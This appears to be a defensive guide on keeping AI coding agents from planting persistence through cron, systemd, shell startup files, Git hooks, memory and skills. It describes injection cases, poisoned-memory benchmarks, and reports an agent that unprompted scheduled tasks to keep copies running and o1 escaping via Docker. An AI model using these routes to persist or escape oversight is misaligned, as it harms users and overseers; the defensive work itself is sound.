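Cron, the traditional Linux scheduler, is a daemon that starts with the computer and runs in the background. It runs as root so that it can start jobs under any account. It reads its jobs from tables called crontabs, in which each line gives a time and a command. According to Debian's *CRON(8)*, each user's table is a file in `/var/spool/cron/crontabs`, and the system's own jobs are in `/etc/crontab` and `/etc/cron.d`. Cronie, another version of cron, keeps users' tables directly in `/var/spool/cron`,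 according to its manual page, *cron(8)*.

Suppose a hidden instruction leads the agent to add a job to Maya's crontab on Monday afternoon, and no sandbox is in the way.

1. The change updates the modification time of the directory that holds the tables.
2. Cron wakes every minute and checks that time. It reloads the changed table, so nobody has to restart anything.
3. At the scheduled time, cron starts a child process that runs the command as Maya. The manual page *crontab(5)* gives the rule that a command runs under the user who owns the table. In the system's own tables, each job names its user, as Oracle's *Working With cron* explains.

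The job is started by cron rather than by the harness or a shell the agent used, so it wouldn't inherit an agent sandbox's limits. It has Maya's full access to files and the network, with no command filter or approval prompt. Even if Maya has ended the session and the hidden instruction has disappeared from the web page, the job is still in the table, and cron will run it at every scheduled time.

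Maya may not notice the job. By default, cron logs the start of each job, but it mails the crontab's owner only if the job prints output.

### Scheduled jobs that agents and malicious packages have created

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entry on cron, *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), lists 16 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have used the scheduler. Two of the programs, Exaramel and Gomir, use cron when they lack administrator rights. An agent on Maya's laptop could do the same, because users can normally add jobs to their own cron tables without an administrator.

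In tests, manipulated coding assistants have installed cron jobs for lasting access, created user accounts and changed the system's login settings. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes these tests, which used AIShellJack, a collection of 314 attack payloads covering 70 of the catalogue's techniques. Each test gave an assistant a poisoned file of coding rules and an ordinary programming task, and recorded the commands the assistant ran. These results are good evidence that models will carry out such instructions, but weak evidence about what a sandbox would have blocked. At least one of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes an injection that could give the attacker persistent access to the machine.

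A model may also use a scheduler without an attacker's prompting. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an agent that copied itself between machines on a contained test network. In one run, the agent registered its copy with the machine's service manager, which would restart the copy if it stopped. In another, it created a scheduled task that relaunched the copy periodically. Neither the prompts nor the success criteria called for this. The agent had the general goal of keeping a copy running, so these two runs don't show that a coding agent would do the same while fixing a web shop. But a coding agent told to keep a test server running would have a similar reason to use a scheduler.

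Malicious packages also plant jobs that run later. The Hacker News (2026) reports on TrapDoor, a campaign that began on May 22, 2026 and targeted cryptocurrency and AI developers. Several of its packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry, shared one payload. According to Socket, the security company that analyzed it, the payload stole credentials and then added persistence through cron, systemd, shell startup files, Git hooks, SSH and the instruction files of two coding agents. If an agent that could write only to its workspace had installed one of these packages, the payload could have changed only the Git hooks and instruction files inside the project. The agent's sandbox wouldn't have helped if Maya had installed the package in her own terminal.

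### Why a write scope blocks a new cron job

Maya can't edit her own table directly, even without a sandbox. On Debian, the directory that holds the tables belongs to root and to a group called `crontab`. Its permission bits, in the usual octal notation, are 1730:

- The 1 is the sticky bit, which stops users from deleting or replacing each other's files.
- The 7 gives root, the owner, full access.
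- The 3 lets members of `crontab` create files and open them by name, but not list the directory.
- The 0 gives everyone else no access.

Maya isn't root or a member of `crontab`, so the 0 applies to her. To change her table, she has to use a helper program, also called `crontab`. The helper is setgid, so it runs with the rights of the `crontab` group even when Maya starts it. According to Debian's *crontab.1*, this arrangement exists so that the helper can check that the user may schedule jobs and that the table's syntax is valid before accepting it.

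The crontab helper used to run with root privileges. *Make crontab SGID crontab* (Kastner, 2016) reduced these to the privileges of the crontab group, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the helper now gains much less.

In a Linux sandbox, crontabs are outside the workspace and on read-only mounts, so no process in the sandbox can save one, whatever groups it belongs to.

The `no_new_privs` flag, which bubblewrap sets, is a separate restriction that makes the kernel ignore the helper's setgid mark. The helper still starts, but it has only Maya's own groups, so the 0 applies to it as well. Either restriction would be enough on its own.

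The same missing right seems to have caused a problem described in *user unable to access "crontab -e"* (2026), a Debian mailing-list thread from July. A user reported that after a system upgrade the helper opened a blank file, although the table still existed and cron still seemed to be running its jobs. A reply suggested checking whether the helper was still setgid. A sandboxed agent could get a similarly misleading result and tell Maya that she has no scheduled jobs.

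### When the block fails

The block applies only to commands that run in the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting turns the warning into an error.

If Maya approves a retry of `crontab` outside the sandbox, the helper regains its group privileges. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, so they can use the helper normally. The built-in file tools can't edit the table, because the harness isn't a member of the `crontab` group.

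Maya also must not run the harness as root, because root can write to the tables without the helper. macOS doesn't have `no_new_privs`, so the Seatbelt profile has to block the write there.

An existing job is also a weakness if it runs a file in the workspace. Suppose Maya's crontab runs `/home/maya/shop/scripts/backup.sh` every night. The agent can edit that script, and cron will run the new version as Maya, even though her crontab hasn't changed. She can prevent this by moving the script out of the workspace or making it read-only. If root's crontab runs the script, the agent can take control of the whole machine. At least two servers in the worm experiment had a script that root's cron ran but other users could change.

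Users who don't need cron can turn it off for their account. The file `/etc/cron.allow` lists the users who may schedule jobs, and `/etc/cron.deny` lists those who may not. According to MITRE ATT&CK, only root may use cron if neither file exists. This default varies between systems, so creating `cron.allow` is safer. On Debian, if cron's helper program can't read these files, cron denies access to all users until someone corrects the permissions. The allow list also applies to `crontab` commands run outside the sandbox, but not to other schedulers.

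### Other schedulers and the sockets that reach them

Most current Linux distributions manage services with systemd, which can also run programs on a timer. A timer normally consists of two text files, one with the time and one with the command. Maya's timers are in `~/.config/systemd/user`, and a systemd process running under Maya's account starts them. Limiting the agent's writes to the workspace prevents it from creating files in that directory.

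Some systems replace the cron daemon with systemd-cron, which automatically translates crontabs into systemd timers, according to its manual page (Detiste, 2014). A new crontab line is just as dangerous on those systems, and the same write scope blocks it.

A program can also create a timer without writing a file, by sending a request to systemd over D-Bus, a messaging system reached through a Unix socket. If a sandboxed command can connect to that socket, it can make systemd start a program as systemd's own child process, outside the sandbox. Bubblewrap's documentation warns about this and suggests a filtering proxy, `xdg-dbus-proxy`, for sandboxes that need some access to D-Bus, though coding commands rarely do.

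Maya's earlier bubblewrap command leaves this route open because it makes the whole disk visible, including the socket, and read-only mounts don't block connections. She could hide the socket or use a seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which would also block access to similar services. The `no_new_privs` flag doesn't help, because systemd doesn't run under it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a process under the flag can still receive already-open files from another program through a socket.

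launchd, the macOS equivalent of systemd, reads job files from `~/Library/LaunchAgents` and runs those jobs as the user. Jobs in `/Library/LaunchDaemons` run as root by default. A Seatbelt profile can block writes to both folders, but it also has to block requests that programs send to launchd directly. Macs also support cron, and MITRE ATT&CK lists Janicab, a malicious program that used a cron job on Macs.

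File rules offer less protection against Windows scheduled tasks, because a command creates a task by sending a request to the Task Scheduler service, which writes the file. Under OpenAI's Windows sandbox, the request comes from a separate account, so the new task shouldn't run as Maya. It might still run without the restricted token, so she should test whether a sandboxed command can create tasks. Windows can record each new task as event 4698, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Job*.

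On Windows computers, Claude Code's sandbox runs in WSL2, where Linux programs can normally start Windows programs, including ones that create scheduled tasks. WSL passes these requests to Windows through a Unix socket, which the sandbox blocks, according to Anthropic's documentation. If Maya exempts a command from the sandbox so that it can start Windows programs, the sandbox no longer stops that command from creating scheduled tasks.

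Some agents have built-in schedulers as well. Their jobs belong to the harness, so rules for the operating system's schedulers don't cover them.

### Startup files, login keys and the search path

An agent that can change a shell startup file such as `~/.bashrc` or `~/.zshrc` can make code run later without a scheduler. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which builds Rust programs. A malicious dependency's build script could modify the shell's configuration while the approval prompt shows only an ordinary build command. Limiting writes to the workspace blocks this change, so the user doesn't have to recognize the danger from the command's name.

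The agent might also make the change openly. In a scenario from *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a user asks an agent to follow a shell configuration guide from the web, and the guide contains an attacker's line for `.zshrc`. The user asked for the file to change, so an approval prompt may not help. Maya could have the agent write its suggestions to a file in the project, and she could then read them and copy over the ones she wants. She also needs an Edit deny rule for her startup files, because the Edit tool runs outside the sandbox.

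Many programmers keep their shell startup files in a Git project and link to them from their home directory. If Maya opened such a project as the workspace, the agent could change the commands her shell runs when it starts, without writing outside the workspace.

The file `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` lists the public keys that can log in to Maya's account over SSH. Adding a key runs no code, but it lets an outsider log in as her later if they can reach an SSH server on her computer. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* lists changes to this file among the campaign's methods. Maya could accidentally let the agent edit the file if she made all of `~/.ssh` writable so that Git could record a new server in `known_hosts`. She can avoid this by making only `known_hosts` writable or by adding the server herself.

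When Maya types `git`, her shell searches a list of directories, called the search path, and runs the first program it finds with that name. If an agent can write to a directory early in the list, it can replace a familiar command in every later terminal. A workspace-only scope blocks this. However, some installers put programs in `~/.local/bin`, which is often on the search path, and users may give the agent write access to that directory to make an installer work. Having the agent install tools inside the project is safer.

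### Background processes that outlive the session

A command can start a background process that keeps running after the command ends, at which point Linux gives the process a new parent. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that Claude and Gemini leave background processes behind, while Codex cleans them up. It also notes that the harnesses have no single register of long-running programs and no common way to shut them down.

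A background process that started in the sandbox is less dangerous than a cron job, because the read-only mounts and `no_new_privs` still apply to it after the session ends, and it doesn't survive a restart. It can still write to the workspace, so it could change `cart.py` after Maya reviews the file and before she commits it. A background process that started without a sandbox keeps all of Maya's access.

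On Linux, a harness can use a process namespace to stop everything a command started. When the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others. Bubblewrap can run a small program of its own as this first process, mainly to clean up finished processes. According to its documentation, the sandbox's filesystem lasts until the last process exits, so a harness can't assume that the sandbox closes when the agent's command finishes. The harness has to kill the first process at the end of the session.

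### Files in the workspace that other programs run

A write scope can't block persistence in files that the agent may edit. As before, let W be the set of paths that the agent's processes may change. Let X be the set of files whose contents some program will later run without the agent's limits. The agent can't plant code by changing a file if

$$W \cap X = \emptyset.$$

The home directory's startup files are in X, but a workspace-only scope keeps them out of W. Inside a software project, X and W nearly always overlap, because code is normally meant to be run. Maya can reduce the overlap by making a file read-only, which removes it from W. She can also run the later program in its own sandbox, which removes the file from X.

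**Git hooks.** Read-only rules suit hooks well because ordinary tasks rarely need to change them. Codex, Claude Code and Zed protect `.git/hooks`. But some projects use a hook manager such as Husky, which keeps its scripts in a project folder called `.husky`. Neither Codex nor Claude Code protects that folder by default, so Maya would have to add it to the list of protected paths.

Editor task files, such as VS Code's `.vscode/tasks.json`, list commands that the editor can run, sometimes as soon as someone opens the project. Hive Security reports that Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, used VS Code tasks for persistence in a May 2026 wave that compromised 323 npm packages. Removing a package didn't remove the task, because the task was in the project's own configuration. Editors often require the user to trust a folder before they run its tasks, but this doesn't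 protect Maya if the agent changes the file after she has trusted the folder. Claude Code protects `.vscode` by default. Codex doesn't, so its users need a read-only rule for that folder.

Build scripts and tests are harder to protect because changing them is often part of the task. If the agent edits a test and Maya runs `pytest` in her own terminal, the new code runs with her full access. She can review the changes first, or run her builds and tests in a sandbox too. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime can sandbox programs other than the agent, and a container would also work.

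Reviewing Git's list of changes won't catch all of these files, because the list omits anything inside `.git` and any files that the project tells Git to ignore. Ignored files usually include `node_modules`, which holds installed JavaScript packages, and Python's virtual environments, which contain programs that Maya may run by name. After an agent has installed packages, it is safer to delete these directories and rebuild them in a sandbox than to inspect them.

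Tenable, a security company, recommends installing packages with the `--ignore-scripts` option, which stops npm from running their install scripts. The option doesn't stop code that runs when a program loads the package, which is how TrapDoor's Python packages worked, according to Phoenix Security. Tenable also advises developers to review coding agents' configuration files as they would review code.

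Continuous integration (CI) systems build and test a project on a server, often whenever someone uploads changes. They follow instructions in files such as those under `.github/workflows`. Maya's sandbox doesn't apply on the server, which may hold passwords for publishing packages or updating the live shop. Hive Security advises checking CI files before opening an unfamiliar project. In her own project, Maya should make these files read-only to the agent and have the code-hosting service require a person's approval for any change to them. The approval rule also covers changes that reach the project from somewhere else.

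In July 2026, Pillar Security reported that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could escape their sandboxes because trusted programs on the host acted on files the agents had written. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Cursor fixed one of the flaws in version 3.0.0 and OpenAI fixed one in Codex, while Google judged its two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them. Installing the updates is worthwhile, but a new editor extension can start acting on another project file, so a list of protected paths needs regular review.

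### Locations and the rules they need

The table applies when shell commands run in a working sandbox that can write only to the workspace and a separate temporary directory. It doesn't account for the paths that particular products protect by default.

| Location | Who runs it | Does a workspace-only write scope block it? | Extra rule needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's crontab | Cron, as the user | Yes | Leave the user out of `cron.allow` if they don't need cron |
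| `/etc/crontab` and `/etc/cron.d` | Cron, as the user named in the job | Yes | Never run the harness as root |
| Workspace script used by an existing job | Cron or another scheduler, as the job's user | No | Move the script out of the workspace or make it read-only |
| systemd user timers | The user's systemd process | New files yes, requests through D-Bus no | Hide the D-Bus socket or block Unix sockets |
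| launchd agents | launchd, as the user | New files yes, direct requests no | Block requests to launchd in the Seatbelt profile |
| Windows scheduled tasks | Task Scheduler, as the account set in the task | Not reliably, because a service writes the file | Test whether sandboxed commands can create tasks, and block them if they can |
| Shell startup files | The user's next shell | Yes | Deny edits through the file tools too |
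| `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` | Nobody; the SSH server uses it to admit logins | Yes | Never make all of `~/.ssh` writable |
| Directories on the search path | The user, by typing a command's name | Yes, if they are outside the workspace | Don't add them to the write scope |
| Background processes | Already running, with the sandbox's limits | No | Kill the whole process namespace when the session ends |
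| Git hooks | Git, as the user | No | Protect `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` and any hook manager's folder |
| Editor task files | The editor, as the user | No | Make `.vscode` and similar folders read-only |
| Build scripts, tests and installed packages | The user's own builds and tests | No | Review changes, and run builds in a sandbox |
| CI definitions | A CI server, often with stored passwords | No | Make them read-only, and require approval on the code-hosting service |

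## Protecting the agent's own scheduler, memory and settings

An agent can persist through code that another program runs later, such as a cron job or a Git hook, or through text that a model reads later. Suppose Maya's agent reads a web page about deployment and saves a note that the shop's build logs should go to a certain address. Agents save notes all the time, so nothing about this one would cause the sandbox or the harness to block it. Weeks later, a new session loads the note and the agent sends the logs to a stranger.

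### What a later session reads

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, use the term self-state for any stored resource that can influence an agent's future decisions, tool use or knowledge. They divide it into three kinds:

- Instructions set the agent's role, its rules and how it uses its tools. They include skills, which are short files of guidance for a particular service or workflow.
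- Memory holds what the agent has kept from earlier tasks.
- Configuration holds the settings for each run, along with any scheduled tasks.

Harnesses load some of these files automatically. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) explains that files in the user's home directory, such as `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, normally load at every launch. A bad line in Maya's home directory would therefore affect all her projects. Files in a project load only when the agent starts there, so a bad line in the shop's `CLAUDE.md` would not affect her other projects, but it would reach any colleague who downloads the shop's project and uses the same agent.

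### How often planted text works later

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond to such text. Each test has two requests. During the first, a tool returns attacker-written content, and the agent may keep some of it. The second request is harmless but can trigger the planted content. For comparison, a direct version of each attack has to succeed within a single request.

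The benchmark has 1,896 test cases, including the direct versions, and covers seven models. Most of its tools are simulated. Fixed rules check whether the agent took the harmful actions in the right order and with the attacker's values. The table gives the average success rate across the models, grouped by where the agent stored the content.

| What the attacker planted | Direct attack | Conversation | Memory | Skill |
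|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs information from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

A model can resist an instruction on a web page and still follow it once it appears in the agent's own notes. Planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 3.7% of direct attacks but 35.2% of attacks that went through memory.

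False information is hard to catch because the agent still takes the kind of action the user asked for. In one case, a user told the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the right tool but took the product ID from the attacker's text, so it deleted the wrong product. The user may also have no reason to look for a problem, since six of the seven models still completed more than 60% of the users' own tasks under attack.

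Content that an agent has saved remains after the session ends. When an attack had stored its content but not yet succeeded, Li and colleagues made another harmless request in a new session. For instructions in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, this raised the success rate among stored attacks from 41.0% to 85.6%.

They also compared three defenses on four models. With no defense, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. Warning the model in its prompt reduced this to 21.4%, and marking suspicious tool results reduced it to 19.8%. The best defense also checked each write to memory or skills and blocked those it judged unsafe, but 16.4% of attacks still succeeded.

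These rates apply once hostile text has reached the agent, and don't measure how often that happens. Another limitation is that the tools were simulated. But in OpenCode, a real harness with working file, database and web tools, about 40% of 150 attacks succeeded against each of two models.

The newest model in the main test dates from March 2026, but *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied the same weakness in models including the later GPT-5.5. Its attacks stored a false memory in up to 99.8% of cases on that model, according to *Sleeper Attacks on LLM Agents* (Vaughan, 2026). Poisoned memories then influenced the agent's actions in 60% to 89% of follow-up interactions.

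### The poisoned memory in Claude Code

In April 2026, Cisco described an attack that altered Claude Code's memory without having to persuade the model to save anything. The user asked the agent to set up an unfamiliar project and approved installing its packages. An install script then changed the agent's memory files and settings in the user's home directory. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep an API key, it recommended a source file that the team would commit to Git and gave no security warning.

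The version Cisco tested placed the start of each memory file in the system prompt, which carries the harness's basic instructions. In response, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives them less authority over the model. Anthropic also told Cisco that it regards the user's account as fully trusted. On this view, a script running as the user may change settings and memories, and users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

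Anthropic's position is consistent with how operating systems treat accounts, but few people can review every install script. Running installations in a sandbox that can write only to the project protects Maya better, because every file the script changed was outside the project. That sandbox wouldn't stop the agent from saving a bad memory through a built-in tool, which is the route Li and colleagues tested.

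### Why file permissions can't separate good notes from bad ones

Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of what an access check can see. For a file such as `MEMORY.md`, let $L$ be the set of legitimate changes and $A$ the set of changes an attacker causes. Let $\pi(x)$ be the information that the check receives about a change $x$, such as the account, the file and the type of operation. If

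$$\pi(a) = \pi(\ell) \quad \text{for some } a \in A \text{ and } \ell \in L,$$

then the check has to give both changes the same answer. When an agent adds a line to its memory, the account, file and operation are the same whether the line came from Maya or from a web page.

One study tested five ways of protecting `MEMORY.md` against six kinds of change on Linux. Making the file read-only stopped direct writes, but the agent could still delete or replace it, even when root owned it, because those operations depend on the directory's permissions. Landlock, AppArmor and the filesystem's immutable flag each blocked all six changes, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

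Monitoring had a similar problem. AIDE, a program that detects changed files, flagged 52 of 55 attack runs but also 32 of 60 normal ones. A small decision tree flagged only 3 normal runs, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those.

### How Sleeper Channels classifies delayed attacks

A check that tracks where text came from could distinguish between some of these changes. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* proposes such a check for agents like OpenClaw that run continuously.

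The paper classifies attacks by where the planted content persists and how far the trigger is separated from the planting. The content may persist in the conversation, long-term memory, a skill the agent wrote, a file, or a scheduled job. The attack may take effect in the same session or a later one. It may arrive by email and take effect through chat, reach one of the owner's contacts, or run outside the agent's process. An attack can combine several of these separations.

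The main example is a scheduled job in OpenClaw, where only the owner can create such jobs. An attacker emails a tip about a daily health check, with a web address the attacker controls. The agent saves a summary of the email to its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw accepts the job because the owner asked for it. The owner sees that the agent is scheduling a task, but not that the address came from a stranger.

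### Three tiers of defense

**Labels in the prompt.** The first tier, D1, labels each piece of content with its source and instructs the model to refuse actions based on untrusted sources. OpenClaw already does something similar by marking outside content and adding a security warning. In a test, one unnamed model received this warning, the poisoned note and the owner's request, and it produced a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. The test was small and covered only one scenario, but it shows that the warning can't be relied on.

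**A gate outside the model.** The second tier, D2, makes the decision in ordinary code. Every item that reaches the agent gets a label with its channel, sender and device. When the agent derives something new, such as a summary, the new item inherits the labels of everything that went into it. If $\tau(b)$ is the set of labels that item $b$ received on arrival and $\Pi(b)$ is the set it has accumulated, then

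$$\Pi(f(b_1, \dots, b_n)) = \bigcup_i \big(\tau(b_i) \cup \Pi(b_i)\big).$$

Inheritance matters because summarizing can remove the signs of an attack. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary may lose the obviously malicious wording and the record of its source but keep the part that triggers the action. Under D2, the owner's note about health checks still carries the label of the email's sender.

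The gate checks every consequential action, including sending messages, creating scheduled jobs, installing skills and changing settings. For an action $\alpha$, let $\Pi_\alpha$ contain the labels of everything that contributed to it, and let $T$ be the sources the owner trusts. For an action of a known type whose inputs all have known sources, the rule is

$$\text{Allow}(\alpha) \iff \Pi_\alpha \subseteq T \ \text{ or the owner has approved exactly } \alpha.$$

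The gate ties the approval to one action by computing a digest, a short fingerprint of the action's type, inputs, arguments, target and device. The approval contains this digest, an expiry time and a number that works only once. If the web address changes after the owner has approved the job, the digest no longer matches and the gate refuses the job. Creating the same job again requires a new approval.

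The paper's soundness theorem for D2 rests on seven assumptions:

1. Every read or write of content passes through one of the gate's ten checkpoints.
2. The gate sets each label from an authenticated source, and the model can't edit it.
3. The gate can list everything that contributed to an action, and it refuses the action when it can't.
4. Approvals arrive only through a separate, hardware-verified channel that the model can't write to.
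5. Nobody can forge an approval, for example because it carries a digital signature.
6. The gate keeps a permanent record of used approval numbers, so no approval works twice.
7. Two different actions don't produce the same digest, and the same action always produces the same one.

Under these assumptions, every action the gate allows either draws only on trusted sources or uses up a valid approval that a trusted person gave for exactly that action. The first three assumptions ensure that $\Pi_\alpha$ isn't missing an untrusted source. The other four ensure that the approval is genuine, matches the action and hasn't been used before.

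The theorem doesn't guarantee that content from a trusted source is harmless, or that the owner understands what they are approving. The first assumption is also hard to meet, because a skill that writes a file without passing through a checkpoint bypasses the gate. The paper therefore requires a sandbox or virtual machine around the agent. The researchers' code covers five of the ten checkpoints, and only for the scheduled-job example. They haven't deployed the gate or measured how much useful work it would block.

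For a coding agent, the gate could require frequent approvals. It treats everything that has appeared in the conversation as contributing to the next action, so once Maya's agent has read one untrusted web page, every later consequential action in the session needs her approval. The paper's list of such actions includes writing files outside a scratch area, so even an edit to `cart.py` could need approval unless the project counts as scratch. The gate makes more sense for rare actions with lasting effects, such as scheduling a task or installing a skill.

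The third tier, D3, adds a signed list of the actions that each skill may attempt. Without explicit approval, a skill may do at most two of three things: process untrusted content, change stored state, and communicate externally. These limits stop a skill that rewrites itself from gaining new abilities unnoticed.

### Settings and instruction files

An agent should never be able to change the settings that define its own permissions. Codex and Claude Code protect their own settings from sandboxed commands by default, but Claude Code's file tools rely on permission checks instead. Anthropic documents that the `bypassPermissions` mode skips permission prompts even for writes to protected paths. Maya should use that mode only in a container or virtual machine that holds nothing she needs to protect.

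Instruction files and skills are also worth making read-only. The agent can write a suggested change to a separate file, and Maya can read it before copying it over. This adds little work because good instructions don't change often. Skills deserve the most attention because instructions planted in them succeeded most often in Li and colleagues' tests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents save new skills without inspecting them.

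The sandbox and the harness's permission rules have to enforce the read-only rule. Chen and colleagues' tests showed that the agent can still replace the file if write permission is removed only from the file itself.

### Scheduled tasks

Claude Code has three schedulers of its own. The table follows Anthropic's comparison of them, except for the permissions row, which comes from its guide to cloud tasks and an older version of the comparison.

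| | Cloud task | Desktop task | `/loop` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Anthropic's cloud by default | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| Local files | No, it works on a fresh copy of the project | Yes | Yes |
| Needs an open session | No | No | Yes |
| After a restart | Continues | Continues | Returns when the user resumes the session, with exceptions |
| Permissions | The user doesn't choose a permission mode | Set for each task | Same as the session |

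Approval for a scheduled task should apply only to the exact prompt the user approved. Fast.io's guide *Claude Scheduled Tasks* advises users to run a new desktop task once and choose "always allow" for each tool it needs, so that later runs don't stop to ask. The task's prompt is an ordinary text file in `~/.claude/scheduled-tasks`. The saved approvals apply to tools, so if someone changed the prompt, the new version could run with the permissions the user gave to the old one.

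A write scope limited to the project stops shell commands from writing to that folder, and an Edit deny rule does the same for the file tools. Maya can also store a checksum of each prompt she has reviewed somewhere the agent can't write to, and check the prompts against these from time to time. If a prompt tells the agent to follow `docs/nightly.md`, that file needs the same protection, because changing it changes the task.

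Scheduled runs also need narrower limits than attended ones, because nobody is there to notice a strange command. If $W_a$ and $R_a$ are the write and read scopes of an attended session, a scheduled run's scopes should satisfy

$$W_s \subseteq W_a, \qquad R_s \subseteq R_a,$$

and in practice both should usually be much smaller. A nightly report on outdated packages needs to read the project and write to one `reports` folder. It doesn't need Maya's credentials, and it has no reason to change the agent's memory.

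A `/loop` task meets this standard only if Maya starts it from an already restricted session. A cloud task can't read the SSH key on her laptop, but Anthropic notes that it runs shell commands and can use any connectors to outside services that she includes. She should attach only the repositories and connectors that the task needs.

### Memory that the agent maintains itself

Memory is the hardest to protect, because an agent that can't update its memory loses most of the benefit. Turning memory off is still reasonable for work on untrusted material. Vaughan describes separate Codex switches for using memories and for generating them. Another setting, `disable_on_external_context`, turns memory off in conversations that include web searches or results from MCP tools. With this setting, Maya's agent could still use memory for ordinary work on the shop, but it wouldn't remember anything from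 a session in which it had looked up documentation.

Screening new memories interferes less, but it misses some attacks. Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that such checks admit records that look harmless and become harmful only when combined with others or when a trigger appears. Screening only text may also miss instructions that enter memory from images and PDFs, which *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) studies along with instructions from text.

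A more promising approach is to let the agent save anything but limit which actions a memory can authorize. The firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* stores each memory with its source, a trust level and a history of how the agent transformed it. The agent can then use a note from a web page to answer a question, but not as authorization to send a file. The D2 gate similarly labels new memories without blocking them and intervenes only when the agent tries to act.

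Evidence on how these defenses affect normal use is limited. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on five long, harmless conversations. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Together they used 4.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process. But one defense, which used a model to judge whether each retrieved memory seemed trustworthy, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An audit of a sample of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for withholding only 2.

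The provenance check in that study never blocked anything, because it treated every message as coming from the user. It is still unknown how much the check would reduce the usefulness of an agent that reads web pages all day. Most studies don't measure such losses. They report only how many attacks succeed, so a defense that deleted every memory would score well. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) instead reports how much of a memory's ordinary usefulness remains.

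Chen and colleagues suggest making each memory update a separate security decision, for example through a trusted program that decides which of the agent's proposed changes to apply. Maya can do this by hand if the agent writes its proposals to a project file and she copies the useful ones into memory at the end of the session. This works for a few lasting facts, such as which database the shop uses. If the agent also proposed an entry for every task it ran, she would soon stop reading the proposals, so it is better to let the agent write a task log freely and keep later sessions from loading it automatically.

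## Preventing privilege escalation on the host

File limits depend on the agent's processes keeping only the rights they started with. A process can get around the limits by becoming root, gaining another user's rights, or getting a service with more rights to act for it. Any of these can expose files outside the agent's scope, even if every file rule is correct.

### How a correct rule stops working

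Suppose Maya's sandbox lets commands write only in `/home/maya/shop`, and its rules contain no mistakes. A command that becomes root on the host can still remove those rules. It may be able to change the mounts that make the rest of the disk read-only, replace the harness or load code into the kernel.

An agent can gain another user's rights without removing any rule. Say Maya shares a server with a colleague, Tom, and both run small programs from `/srv/tools/bin`. She adds that directory to the write scope so that the agent can update one of her scripts. If the agent changes a program there and Tom later runs it, the new code runs with Tom's user ID and can read files that Maya can't, even though the agent's own processes never wrote outside their scope.

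With a privileged service, the agent's process doesn't gain any rights at all. It sends a request, and the service opens the forbidden file. Let $W$ be the write scope, $S$ the services outside the sandbox that the agent's commands can reach, and $W_s$ the paths that a command can get service $s$ to change. The agent's effective write scope is

$$W_{\text{eff}} = W \cup \bigcup_{s \in S} W_s.$$

Maya's file rules set only $W$. The rest of $W_{\text{eff}}$ depends on which services the commands can reach and which requests each service accepts. One service that runs as root can be enough to make $W_{\text{eff}}$ the whole disk. The same is true of the read scope.

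### Passwordless sudo and setuid programs

`sudo` normally requires the user's password before it runs a command as root. An administrator can turn this check off for an account, and many Linux images for cloud servers and development containers turn it off by default. An unsandboxed agent in such an account can become root with one ordinary command. Even where `sudo` requires a password, it caches a successful password check for a few minutes, so a harness in the same terminal may be able to use `sudo` without a new prompt.

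In a Linux sandbox, `no_new_privs` already prevents this, and it also blocks attacks through flaws in other setuid programs. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile has to provide this protection. Neither covers commands that run outside the sandbox, so Maya should also restore the password check. If a task needs a system package, she can install it herself in another terminal.

Some administrators let the agent run only one command as root without a password. This is safe only if the agent can't change the program or its settings, and if the program can't start other programs. Many editors, package managers and build tools can start other programs, so allowing one of them may give the agent full root access.

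A dedicated account without `sudo` rights gives Maya a second line of defense. If the sandbox fails to start, the kernel's ordinary permission check still keeps the agent from accessing her SSH key, because the key's permission bits exclude everyone but her. However, the agent can read any file she has left readable to everyone. On Linux, members of the `docker` group can normally control the Docker service, and therefore the machine, so the agent's account should belong only to its own group and, if necessary, one more for the shared project.

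The separate account doesn't help when Maya runs the agent's code under her own, so she should run the project's tests under the agent's account as well.

### The Docker socket and other privileged services

Docker starts containers through a background service that normally runs as root. A program that can connect to the service's socket can ask for a container with any host directory attached, and root in that container can change the files there. The service doesn't check whether the requesting user could have opened those files directly, so access to the socket amounts to root access on the host.

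A model has used this kind of access before. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model found a misconfigured Docker interface on the machine that hosted the test, then used it to start containers and read protected files. It was trying to complete its task, and no attacker had told it to do this.

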